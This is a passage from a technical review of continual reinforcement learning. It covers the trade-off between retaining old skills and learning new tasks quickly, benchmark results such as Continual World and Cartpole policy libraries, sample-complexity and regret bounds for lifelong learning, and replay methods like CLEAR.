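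Retention therefore improves sample efficiency. The success rate averaged over all steps of the ten visits is 0.37 for the agent that retains everything, 0.05 for the forgetful agent, and 0.09 for the forgetful agent at double speed. Partial retention also helps. If an agent loses the equivalent of half its accumulated practice between visits, its success rate at the end of a visit settles at 0.18, the same as for an agent that forgets everything but learns twice as fast.

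A flat stretch at the start of the curve now counts against the argument. If it lasts $0.5c$ steps, the forgetful agent never gets out of it, even at double speed, while the agent that retains everything reaches 0.39 by the end of the tenth visit. This assumes that practice during the flat stretch makes progress that the agent can retain. If the agent is waiting for a lucky first success, it has nothing to retain until then.

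For a recurring task, the total practice over all $K$ visits, $K \cdot B$, matters rather than the length of one block. If that total is also much shorter than $c$, slow learning is still the main limit. Three visits of $0.1c$ would take an agent with perfect retention only to 0.26.

Parts of a task can recur even when the whole task does not, such as CT8's rule for when to wait and when to branch. If a retained skill let an agent start each new task at a success rate of 0.5, the agent would end a block of length $0.1c$ at 0.55 instead of 0.095. Under the forward-transfer score, this would count as faster learning. The third premise therefore still holds if taken literally, but it is no longer a reason for a designer to work on learning speed instead of retention.

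### Ten robot tasks, shown twice

Wołczyk and colleagues think the field gives forgetting too much weight. They argue that its usual benchmarks can measure forgetting but are poorly suited to measuring forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks help with later ones. Digit images with shuffled pixels, or a series of Atari games, have little useful structure in common. Their benchmark, Continual World, uses related robot tasks instead. They used it to compare seven continual-learning methods with fine-tuning, which keeps training without protecting old skills. They typically ran each method 20 times on CW20, a sequence of ten tasks shown twice.

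The table gives averages over the 20 blocks. The level at the end of each block is the sum of final performance and forgetting.

| Method | How it protects earlier tasks | Level at end of block | Forgetting | Final performance | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | no protection | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | alters updates that conflict with stored examples | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
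| PackNet | freezes some weights after each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | penalises changes to important weights | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| MAS | the same, with another measure of importance | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| VCL | penalises changes to a probability distribution over weights | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| L2 | penalises changes to all weights equally | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
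| Perfect Memory | replays all past experience | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.34 |

For fine-tuning, forgetting accounts for 0.73 of a total shortfall of 0.95, as expected from the arithmetic for fairly long blocks. On the exponential curve, a level of 0.78 corresponds to a block of about $1.5c$, well past the crossover. Tasks in Continual World therefore do not change early, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence for the three-premise argument.

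Once a method has controlled forgetting, nearly all of the remaining shortfall is unlearned skill (0.38 out of 0.40 for EWC), and the protection seems to cause part of it. The four methods that penalise weight changes performed worse within each block than fine-tuning did, and all four had negative forward transfer. Because Wołczyk and colleagues tuned for final performance, they gave L2 the strongest penalty they tried. Of the methods that prevented forgetting, only PackNet avoided this trade-off, but its forward transfer was still far below the reference value of 0.46.

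No method learned faster on average when the ten tasks were repeated. Forward transfer for fine-tuning fell from 0.32 on the first showing to 0.08 on the second, declining on nine of the ten tasks. For EWC it fell on all ten, by 0.40 on average, although EWC had forgotten almost nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues report a drop from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, though their per-task figures put the second number closer to 0.14. PackNet improved on five tasks and got worse on the other five, with the biggest losses near the end of the stream, when it had few weights left to train because it permanently reserves 5% of them for each task.

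The EWC agent kept its skills but did not learn the repeated tasks any faster. This is weaker evidence against the recurrence objection than it first appears, because the experimenters gave each task a new output head when it appeared a second time, so the agent could not resume where it had left off. With the old head, its success rate would presumably have started close to the old level. Only the shared layers could carry anything over, and Wołczyk and colleagues expected them to help more than they did.

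Wołczyk and colleagues traced part of the problem to what happens when the task switches. At each switch, they emptied the replay buffer and the agent took 10,000 random actions to start refilling it. To test the effect, they trained an agent on a task and then immediately on the same task again. Average forward transfer was only 0.38. Using a single head made no difference. Transfer rose to 0.58 when the agent also kept its old buffer, and to 0.61 when it emptied the buffer but skipped the random actions. They suspect that SAC copes badly with the sudden change in its data.

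Forgetting in the critic is another possible cause. Most of the methods protected only the policy, because protecting the critic as well made EWC much worse. The critic could therefore forget, and had to learn from scratch when a task returned. Wołczyk and colleagues also mention loss of plasticity and poorer exploration as possible causes, but their experiments do not separate these.

In a set of shorter experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues picked three tasks such that the first helps with the third and the second helps less or even hurts. An ideal agent would do at least as well on the third task as one that had skipped the second. In practice the second task reduced the benefit of the first, often so much that methods designed to prevent forgetting did no better than fine-tuning. They take this as a reason to improve memory to help agents learn new tasks faster, which they consider as important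 as keeping old scores high. Meinert and colleagues go a little further, arguing that an agent can avoid forgetting and stay able to learn but still lack much of what a long-lived agent needs.

### Reward along the way or skill at the end

The relative importance of speed and retention also depends on how the agent is scored. For a stream of eight unrelated tasks, each shown once and learned along the exponential curve, one score is the agent's average success during training, which represents the reward it collects. Another is its average success over all eight tasks at the end, which represents final skill.

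| Agent | During training, $B = 0.1c$ | Final, $B = 0.1c$ | During training, $B = 5c$ | Final, $B = 5c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets everything | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Forgets everything, learns twice as fast | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Retains everything | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Retention does not increase the reward collected along the way here at either block length, but it multiplies the final skill score by eight even when the blocks are very short. The third premise is still correct about the short blocks, since unlearned skill makes up 0.905 of a shortfall of 0.988. But the largest part of the shortfall is not necessarily the easiest to reduce, and a forgetful agent would have to learn about 14 times faster to match the final score of one that retains everything.

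Final skill seems the right score for a robot that learns several factory jobs and then has to do all of them, while reward along the way seems better for an assistant that serves one user for years. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) favour the second kind of score in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they propose that a continual agent should maximise its average reward over an endless lifetime, subject to a limit on computation. Under this score, even when a forgotten task reappears, the agent loses little reward if it relearns the task quickly. They compare this to a software engineer who relearns a forgotten programming language at the start of a year-long project.

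When reward is averaged over an infinite lifetime, no finite delay affects the score. An agent could waste its first 10,000 steps and score the same as one that didn't. Kumar and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem when the world keeps changing. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses which of two biased coins to toss and earns a reward for heads. From time to time, a new coin with an unknown bias replaces one of the old ones. An agent that quickly works out which coin is better has longer to benefit before the next replacement, so faster learning raises its average reward throughout its lifetime.

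### When computation is scarce

The learning curve counts steps of interaction, which implies that experience is the scarce resource. In a fast simulator, experience may be abundant, and learning is instead limited by computation. Kumar and colleagues consider this kind of setting, where the agent has plenty of data but can do only a limited amount of computation per step. They point out that with unlimited computation and memory, the agent could solve both of the standard problems by retraining its network from scratch on its entire history after every new observation.

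The three premises still hold, and the arithmetic is the same, if $n$ counts the computation spent on a task and $B$ is the amount the agent can use before the task changes. But retaining old tasks now uses part of that computation. An agent that fills half of every training batch with old examples gives the current task half as much practice, so in a block of $0.1c$ it reaches 0.049 instead of 0.095. In Continual World, replaying all past experience took 2.2 times as long as fine-tuning, while PackNet took 1.15 times as long.

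Discarding old learning also has drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that predicts electricity prices. Every month, its operators replace it with a new one trained on the last twelve months of data. This wastes the computation used to train earlier networks and rules out any skill that takes more than a year of data to develop.

When simulation takes little compute, the designer usually decides when a block ends and can lengthen it if the agent hasn't finished learning. The argument about learning speed is stronger when something else ends the block, such as a change in what a user wants or wear in a robot's joints.

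### Forgetting what will not come back

The last objection is that forgetting may be the right thing to do. An agent of limited size that keeps everything has less room for what it needs now. Suppose electricity prices follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large network can learn both patterns and eventually stop changing, but a network too small to hold both does better to relearn the current one each season. It has to keep learning even though the yearly cycle stays the same.

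Kumar and colleagues tested the value of forgetting on a stream of digit-recognition tasks. Each task shuffles the pixels and labels in its own way, so learning one should hardly help with another. The first task returns in every other block, and the others appear only once. At each step, the network receives 16 new images and makes one update, using those images and 16 from its replay buffer. The score is the average accuracy on new images as they arrive, over the whole stream.

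When tasks came in blocks of 2,000 steps, long enough for the network to reach 100% accuracy, an agent that could store 1,000 examples forgot the tasks that never returned, while one that could store a million remembered them. Their average accuracy was still similar.

In a second comparison, where tasks did return, one agent kept its network and buffer throughout, while another erased both after every block and had to relearn the recurring task each time. Erasing reduced accuracy only a little with blocks of 20,000 steps, but noticeably more with blocks of 2,000 steps.

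The learning-curve model gives the same pattern. Once a block lasts several time constants, starting from 0 lowers the average success over the block by about $c/B$, which is 0.2 for a block of $5c$ and 0.02 for a block of $50c$. Even the shorter blocks in this experiment lasted past convergence, so it does not show how much forgetting lowers success when blocks end early. The model suggests the loss is large for a recurring task. The agent in the experiment also receives its examples whatever it does, so it never has to explore. Relearning a task with sparse rewards could take far longer.

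As Kumar and colleagues reduced the width of the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10, with blocks of 20,000 steps, the agent that erased everything began to do better than the one that kept everything. At a width of 10, the accuracy of the agent that kept everything declined over the stream, which they attribute to loss of plasticity. Part of the benefit of erasing may therefore come from having a fresh network rather than from the space that forgetting frees.

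Forgetting is still not safe in general, because the agent has to know what it will not need. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it could learn to predict this. For example, it could learn that questions about ice cream come back every summer, while questions about repairing an old computer model gradually stop.

Some researchers expect that agents will always be too small for their world, an idea Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They argue that more computing power would not help the agent catch up, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. Amii's summary of an earlier talk by Javed, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), makes the stronger claim that even infinite data would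 not enable the agent to represent the best policy.

This adds a third part to the shortfall. On the exponential curve, an agent with enough practice approaches a success rate of 1. In a big world it would level off below that, and neither faster learning nor better retention would close the remaining gap. The agent could still do well by keeping up with the part of the world it currently faces, so learning speed matters throughout its life. It would also benefit from retaining what is likely to come up again soon.

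Sutton and Javed now have a company, Oak Lab, built around this view. Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 to start it (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm meant to keep networks able to learn. These positions are compatible because an agent that no longer overwrites skills by accident would still have to choose which ones to keep.

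*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic possibility, based on the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that larger models tend to converge on the same representation of the world. If this is right, a large enough simulator might come close to the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in it should work in the real world without further learning.

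## How many samples a new task needs

An agent needs some minimum amount of experience with an unfamiliar task before it can act well. Theorists have worked out roughly how large that minimum is, when earlier tasks can lower it, and how long a task has to last for them to do so.

### Counting the mistakes

The standard measure of sample complexity comes from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis, and *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates it. It compares two quantities at every step $t$. $V^*(s_t)$ is the return that the best policy would get from the current state, and $V^{\mathcal{A}}_t(s_t)$ is the return that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ would get by carrying on from there. The algorithm makes a mistake at step $t$ if

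$$V^{\mathcal{A}}_t(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Its sample complexity is a limit that the total number of mistakes stays within, with probability at least $1-\delta$, on any task of a given size. The mistakes need not come early. An agent can act well for a long time and then wander into a part of the environment that it has never explored.

The number of samples needed to learn a single unknown task grows at least in proportion to the number of states $S$ times the number of actions $A$. For example, a task might have $S$ rooms with $A$ levers in each. Every lever pays out half of the time, except one in each room that pays out with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$. Pulling one lever gives no information about the others, and detecting a difference of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ pulls. The agent therefore needs about $SA/\epsilon^2$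 pulls before it can choose well in most rooms. With 100 rooms, 5 levers in each and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 50,000 pulls.

In most tasks, the agent also has to travel between states, and its actions have delayed consequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved upper and lower bounds on the number of mistakes that match up to logarithmic factors, though the upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible outcomes. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled an easier case, where the learner can request a sample of any action in any state, as a simulator might allow. They proved that

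$$O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

samples are enough. They also proved that a learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by about 1,000.

These bounds describe the worst case, where experience in one state is useless in every other. A neural network can need far fewer samples when similar states call for similar actions. The bounds' dependence on $SA$ is best understood as a result of knowing nothing about a task beforehand.

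### Explore the task or assume it is familiar

Brunskill and Li (2015), in *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far earlier tasks can reduce the number of samples a new task needs. Their agent faces $N$ tasks in sequence, for $B$ steps each. Each task is one of $C$ possible tasks, which share their states and actions but differ in their rewards or dynamics. The agent doesn't know $C$, what the possible tasks are, or which one it is facing, and an adversary may choose the order. One application they suggest is a system that serves a series of users who fall into a few types.

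An agent that has met the current task before can save a lot of time by reusing what it knows. But if it wrongly assumes that the task is familiar, it may follow an old policy that never visits the one place where the new task differs, and so get no evidence of its error. The only safe way to find out whether the task is new is to explore all of it, which takes many samples, and those samples are wasted if the task is an old one.

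Brunskill and Li turn this dilemma into a version of the coupon-collector problem. In the classic problem, a collector receives random coupons and wants to know how long it will take to get all $C$ types. In their online version, the collector receives a coupon face down and has to decide whether to pay to look at it. Looking corresponds to exploring a task fully, and not looking corresponds to assuming that the task is familiar. The cost of each choice, in mistakes, depends on whether the task really is familiar:

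| | Familiar task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it is familiar | $\rho_0$, the cost of working out which stored task it is | $\rho_3$, up to the whole block of $B$ steps |
| Explore it fully | $\rho_1$, the cost of a needless exploration | $\rho_2$, the cost of a necessary exploration |

The cheapest case is $\rho_0$ and the most expensive is $\rho_3$. The agent finds out whether the task was new only if it explores.

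If tasks arrive at random and the agent knows how rare the rarest one is, it can explore every task in an initial phase until it has probably seen them all, and then stop exploring. This explore-first strategy fails if an adversary holds a task back until the initial phase is over. Brunskill and Li's own strategy, called forced exploration, never stops completely. It explores task number $i$ with probability

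$$i^{-1/2},$$

so it always explores the first task, explores the fourth with probability 1/2 and the hundredth with probability 1/10. Over 80 tasks this comes to about 16 full explorations.

The exponent balances two kinds of waste. If the probability were $i^{-\alpha}$, the expected cost beyond that of an agent that always knew whether a task was new would be at most

$$C\rho_3 N^{\alpha} + \frac{\rho_1}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}.$$

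The $\rho_3$ term comes from new tasks that the agent mistakes for old ones, and the $\rho_1$ term comes from needless exploration. With $\alpha = 1/2$, both grow like $\sqrt{N}$. Brunskill and Li also prove that no strategy can do better than $\sqrt{N}$ in general, because some task may be so rare that only a lot of exploration would find it.

The full algorithm does the following for each task:

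1. It decides at random, with the probability above, whether to explore.
2. If it explores, it tries every action in every state at least $m$ times. To get to the neglected actions, it plans as if they paid the maximum reward. It then has an estimated model of the task and acts on the best policy for that model.
3. It compares this model with each stored one. If it differs from every stored model by more than the margin of error, for at least one action in one state, the agent stores it as a new task.
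4. If it does not explore, it assumes that one of the stored models is right and gathers only enough evidence to work out which.

### What the theorem promises

The number of steps that step 4 takes depends on the diameter $D$ and the gap $\Gamma$. The diameter is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The gap is defined so that, for any two tasks, some action in some state has outcome probabilities and average reward that differ by more than $\Gamma$. To rule out a stored model, the agent has to try an action whose results the models predict differently. It needs about $1/\Gamma^2$ tries, and reaching the right state takes up to about $D$ steps each time. Testing up to $C$ models therefore takes up to about $CD/\Gamma^2$ steps.

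Brunskill and Li's theorem bounds the number of mistakes over all $N$ tasks. Dividing by $N$ gives the cost per task, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{CD}{\Gamma^2} + \frac{C B}{\sqrt{N}}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}.$$

The term with $\sqrt{N}$ is the number of samples needed to discover the tasks. It shrinks as the stream goes on, and the number of samples per task falls towards $CD/\Gamma^2$, which does not contain $S$ or $A$.

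The saving depends heavily on $\Gamma$. With 4 possible tasks and a diameter of 10, $CD/\Gamma^2$ is 4,000 when $\Gamma$ is 0.1 and 16,000 when $\Gamma$ is 0.05. In an environment with 605 states and 27 actions each, there are 16,335 state-action pairs, so at the smaller $\Gamma$ most of the advantage over trying every pair once is gone. Nearly identical tasks are hard to tell apart, but confusing them also matters less, so the agent can treat tasks as the same when their difference is too small to affect its reward much.

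### A robot that paints boxes with strangers

These numbers of states, actions and tasks come from Brunskill and Li's main simulation. A robot holds a box while a person paints it, and people differ in how they want it positioned. The state is the box's horizontal position (5 values), vertical position (11) and tilt (11). Each action moves the box by at most one step in each of these dimensions, so there are $3^3 = 27$ actions. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues had earlier identified four types of user from data on 15 people. Each of the simulation's 80 tasks is a session with a user whose type is drawn at random. One type makes up 7% of users and the others 31% each. A session lasts 49,005 steps, three times the number of state-action pairs.

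The explore-first strategy needs a long initial phase here because one type is rare. The reported averages imply that this phase covered about 63 of the 80 tasks. The table gives the average reward per task over 30 runs:

| Strategy | Initial phase | Later tasks | All 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first | 18,305 | 19,428 | 18,543 |
| Forced exploration | 18,745 | 19,012 | 18,801 |

Forced exploration did better by 2.4% in the initial phase and 1.4% overall, differences that are small but statistically significant. They may be small because the sessions were long, so an agent could explore a task fully and still have time to benefit from what it learned. Brunskill and Li report no results for an agent that learned each task from scratch, so the simulation shows that one way of sharing knowledge works better than another, but not how much sharing helps.

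In a smaller test, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid in which one corner usually held the reward. An adversary waited until the explore-first agent had finished exploring, then presented a fourth task with the familiar reward in one corner and a better one in the opposite corner. The explore-first agent found the better reward only by chance. The agent with forced exploration eventually found it and collected more reward.

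### The theorem needs long tasks

The theorem assumes that every task lasts long enough for the agent to explore it fully. Brunskill and Li give the minimum block length as

$$B_0 = O\!\left(SA\,q\,\log\frac{SAN}{\delta}\,\max\{\Gamma^{-2}, D^2\}\right),$$

where $q$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. Their supporting lemmas seem to require a further factor of $D$. The condition is much more demanding than the $CD/\Gamma^2$ that the theorem promises in return. In the box-painting simulation, $SA \cdot D^2$ alone is about 1.6 million steps, more than 30 times the length of a session. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simulation. That the algorithm worked anyway suggests that the condition is stricter than it needs to be for tasks like this one, where each action always has the same effect.

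Still, some condition of this kind is hard to avoid. Brunskill and Li explain why it is risky to let the agent stop exploring halfway. The actions tried so far may look just like those of a familiar task, while an untried action gives more reward than anything the agent knows. When a task ends before the exploration does, the agent has no reliable model to store. If this happens every time, the agent goes through the full slow start in every block and never reaches the stage where new tasks need fewer samples.

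The agent could combine partial explorations from several blocks if it knew which blocks held the same task, but this is hard to work out without task identity. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies streams in which each episode draws its task from an unknown mixture without telling the agent which one. For tasks that differ enough, it establishes a nearly exact threshold for how long episodes must be for efficient learning. According to *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024), all earlier algorithms without a minimum episode length or strong assumptions needed a number of samples that grows like $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the length of the episode. With 27 actions and 10 steps, that is about 200 trillion. The paper gives the first sample-efficient algorithm without these requirements, so an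 agent can sometimes learn even very short tasks, at least when there are few possible tasks.

### When changes never stop

A different branch of the theory measures regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that always follows the best policy for the current task. For a stream of $N$ blocks and $T$ steps in all, Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, prove a regret bound of order

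$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,N\,T}.$$

If the number of blocks is fixed, this grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent gets older. If instead the task changes every $B$ steps forever, then $N = T/B$ and the bound becomes

$$D\,S\sqrt{A/B}\;\cdot T.$$

The total guaranteed loss now grows in proportion to time, so the guaranteed loss per step never shrinks, however long the agent runs. Only longer blocks reduce it, and halving it requires blocks four times as long.

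This upper bound can be very loose. With rewards of at most 1 per step, it is informative only if $B$ exceeds $D^2S^2A$, which is about 10 million steps for the box-painting task even with $D = 1$. But a constant rate of change leads to the same kind of growth in much simpler problems. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like the coins in Kumar and colleagues' example. If the payoffs change with probability $T^{-\xi}$ at each step, the best achievable regret grows like $T^{1-\xi/2}$. This is $\sqrt{T}$ when $\xi = 1$, where only a handful of changes happen in the whole run, and $T$ when $\xi = 0$, where the rate of change is constant.

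Many reassuring results in this field therefore depend on changes becoming rarer as runs get longer. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) points out that earlier work treats the number of changes as constant, which in effect assumes that the probability of a change at any step is inversely proportional to the length of the run.

These bounds assume that a change can replace everything the agent has learned. Amani, Yang and Cheng (2022), in *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show how different things look when it cannot. In their setting the task can change after every single episode, and an adversary may pick the next one. But only the reward changes, the dynamics stay the same, and the agent receives a description of each task. Regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is then at most of order

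$$\sqrt{(d^3 + d'd)\,H^4 K},$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the numbers of features that describe the dynamics and the rewards. The average loss per episode therefore falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The agent achieves this by reusing old experience under new rewards. If a household robot has learned what happens when it pushes a door, it can use this whether the task is to open the door or keep it shut. The simplest version of the algorithm reprocesses all its past data to plan for each new task, while a more elaborate version plans only about $dH\log K$ times in total. The method relies on strong assumptions: the agent has unlimited memory, knows which features matter, and, in the main analysis, knows each task's reward in advance.

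Most streams lie in between. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets both rewards and dynamics vary and gives the agent a fixed number of steps on each task. The agent learns a probability distribution over policies, from which it draws its starting policy for each new task. The analysis links performance to how many recent tasks the agent keeps in memory. With too few, it cannot learn what the tasks have in common, and with too many, learning becomes less efficient.

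### A fixed library for short blocks

Bossens and Sobey tested an agent on blocks too short for convergence. The agent has a fixed number of policies and keeps training them throughout its life. At the start of each episode, it is told which task it faces. It usually picks the policy with the highest lifetime average reward on that task, but with probability 0.1 it picks one at random. The policies' input comes only from the environment and does not include the name of the task.

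Bossens and Sobey decide how many policies to create using task capacity, the average number of tasks that one policy can handle. The theoretical version divides the number of tasks by the smallest number of policies that could solve them all nearly perfectly, even if an agent couldn't learn those policies. In the eight-leaf CT-graph, a policy that isn't told the task can head for only one leaf, so eight tasks need eight policies and the capacity is 1.

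Their main test uses 27 versions of Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps per episode. The versions differ in the mass of the cart and the mass and length of the pole. Bossens and Sobey let a random policy act on each one, looked at how the pole was moving just before it fell, and found about 8 clusters of tasks. This gives a theoretical capacity of about 3.4. They then ran streams of 675 random blocks of 60,000 steps, which gives each task about 25 blocks. The table shows the average score when each task has a fixed policy, over the whole life and over the last ten blocks:

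| Number of policies | DQN, lifetime | DQN, final | PPO, lifetime | PPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8 | 25.1 | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 118.8 | 56.2 | 78.1 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 156.2 | 123.2 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| 9 | 161.5 | 176.0 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| 27 | 147.9 | 179.5 | 68.5 | 84.5 |

DQN earned more over its lifetime with 9 policies than with 27, even though 27 policies prevent forgetting by keeping any task from overwriting another. With 9, each policy serves three tasks and gets three times as much practice, which speeds up learning because the tasks are similar enough for the practice to carry over. With one or two policies, DQN improved quickly at first but then got worse through forgetting, because the policies had to serve tasks that called for different behaviour.

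Bossens and Sobey also define empirical capacity as the number of tasks divided by the smallest number of policies that earns at least 95% of the lifetime reward of one policy per task. It is 6.75 for DQN and 27 for PPO, but both figures overstate how well the agents did. DQN needs only four policies to reach the 95% threshold, although its final score with four is almost a third lower than with 27. PPO needs only one, mainly because it scored far below the maximum of 200 with any number of policies.

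The theoretical estimate was a better guide, since it came to 8 policies and DQN did well with 9. On 125 versions of Cartpole that covered the same range of masses and lengths more finely, DQN again had its best lifetime score with 9 policies (158.0, against 80.3 with one and 128.4 with 27).

Choosing policies by lifetime reward, the part of the method that makes it adaptable, slightly reduced scores on Cartpole but helped on 18 Pacman-like tasks. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings in a small maze and has to chase an object in some tasks and avoid it in others, so the same view can call for opposite actions. On these tasks, choosing by reward raised DQN's lifetime average reward per step from 0.049 to 0.098 with two policies and from 0.105 to 0.154 with four. A separate policy for each task still did much better, at 0.309.

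### Changing the length of the block

Bossens and Sobey also lengthened the Cartpole blocks from 60,000 to 300,000 steps and ran PPO again. With a single policy, the agent lost its earlier skills faster, since it spent longer on each task before returning to the others. With 9 or 27 policies, it converged earlier in its life. Both results fit the learning-curve arithmetic, in which longer blocks leave the agent more to forget and less to learn. But the longer blocks also gave the agent more practice in total, and the same amount of practice in shorter blocks would probably have produced some of the gain.

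Another variation kept the blocks short but sped up learning by relaxing PPO's usual limit on the size of each policy update. This helped only the agent with 27 policies, which could protect what it learned by storing it in separate policies. Its score improved from about 75 to about 100 by the end of its life, while the score of the agent with one policy fell from about 60 to just above 50.

Giving an agent less practice on each task is similar to shortening its blocks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and several variants with evolutionary methods, which improve networks by random changes and selection. The agents went through 20 tasks without being told when the task changed. One method split the usual training budget among eight PPO agents that took turns, so each made only an eighth of the usual updates on a task.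 It beat ordinary PPO on two simple control problems where PPO tends to lose its ability to learn. It did worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because an eighth of the updates was too few to learn the task.

### Fewer numbers to learn

If the agent can't have more time on each task, it can try to learn less per task. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, designed their method for tasks that typically end too soon for an agent to reach its best performance without help from earlier ones. They write the weights of the policy for task $i$ as

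$$\theta^{(i)} = L\,s^{(i)}.$$

$L$ is a table of shared building blocks with $d$ rows, one for each weight of the policy, and $k$ columns. The vector $s^{(i)}$ has $k$ numbers, which determine how the agent mixes the columns for task $i$. When training on a new task, the agent adjusts only $s^{(i)}$, so it searches over $k$ numbers (usually 5 in the simpler experiments) instead of all $d$ weights.

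After training, the agent updates $L$ to include what it has learned. To protect earlier tasks, it keeps a summary of how sensitive performance on each one is to changes in the weights around its old solution. It then uses these summaries to pick the $L$ that works best on average across all tasks, without storing any old experience.

Mendez and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots, with 20 or 50 tasks that varied either gravity or the size and mass of body parts. In all six sets of tasks, the method learned faster than an agent that started from scratch on each task, and in five it ended up with better policies. EWC, one of the weight penalties from the Continual World comparison, used a single policy for every task. That policy was often a good starting point, and EWC learned even faster than the method in four of the six sets. But it did worse than learning from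 scratch in the other two, and it forgot earlier tasks in five of the six.

On robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the factored method was the only one that learned faster than an agent starting from scratch. It forgot a little in a stream of 10 tasks and nothing in a stream of 48. In these experiments it mixed only three building blocks, though every method also had a separate output layer for each task.

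The method requires the identity of each task and assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same source. Because the agent searches only mixtures of the existing building blocks, it can miss a better policy that lies outside them. There are no building blocks at the start, so for each of the first $k$ tasks the agent also adjusts $d$ extra weights, which become a new column of $L$. The earliest tasks therefore benefit much less, and if they end too soon, their columns may be poor.

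## Replay and weight penalties

An agent that uses one network for every task can protect its old skills with replay, which mixes stored experience from old tasks into training. It can also penalise changes to the weights that matter for those tasks. Replay uses memory and takes training time away from the current task. Penalties need much less memory, but they limit how much the network can change to learn the new task. Neither method resolves interference between tasks if the agent cannot tell which task it faces.

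### How CLEAR mixes new and old experience

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced a replay method called CLEAR. It needs no information about which task the agent faces or when the task changes. Training repeats these steps:

1. Many copies of the agent act in the environment. Each one records a short sequence of steps and stores the observations, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities and value estimates that the network produced at the time.
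2. Each copy also draws an old sequence at random from its share of the replay buffer, and sends both sequences to the learner.
3. The learner picks either the new or the old sequence from each pair, usually in equal proportions, and updates the weights.

The batch is therefore no larger than without replay, but only half of it is fresh experience of the current task.

Old sequences need a correction, because an earlier version of the policy chose the actions in them. Let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the earlier policy gave to action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability under the current policy, where $h$ is the network's internal summary of what it has observed. CLEAR uses an existing algorithm, V-Trace, which weights each step by

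$$\rho_t = \min\!\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}\right),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is a fixed cap. If the earlier policy took an action with probability 0.8 and the current one would take it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25. V-Trace then moves the value estimate at step $s$ towards

$$v_s = V(h_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big).$$

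The last bracket measures how much better step $t$ turned out than the agent expected. Each $c_i$ is the same probability ratio with its own cap, so an action that the current policy would almost never take reduces the influence of all later steps.

As the policy drifts away from its old behaviour, the weights on the old actions shrink and the stored experience teaches it less. CLEAR limits this drift with two cloning losses, which apply only to replayed steps:

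$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid h)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(V(h)-V_{\text{replay}}(h)\big)^2.$$

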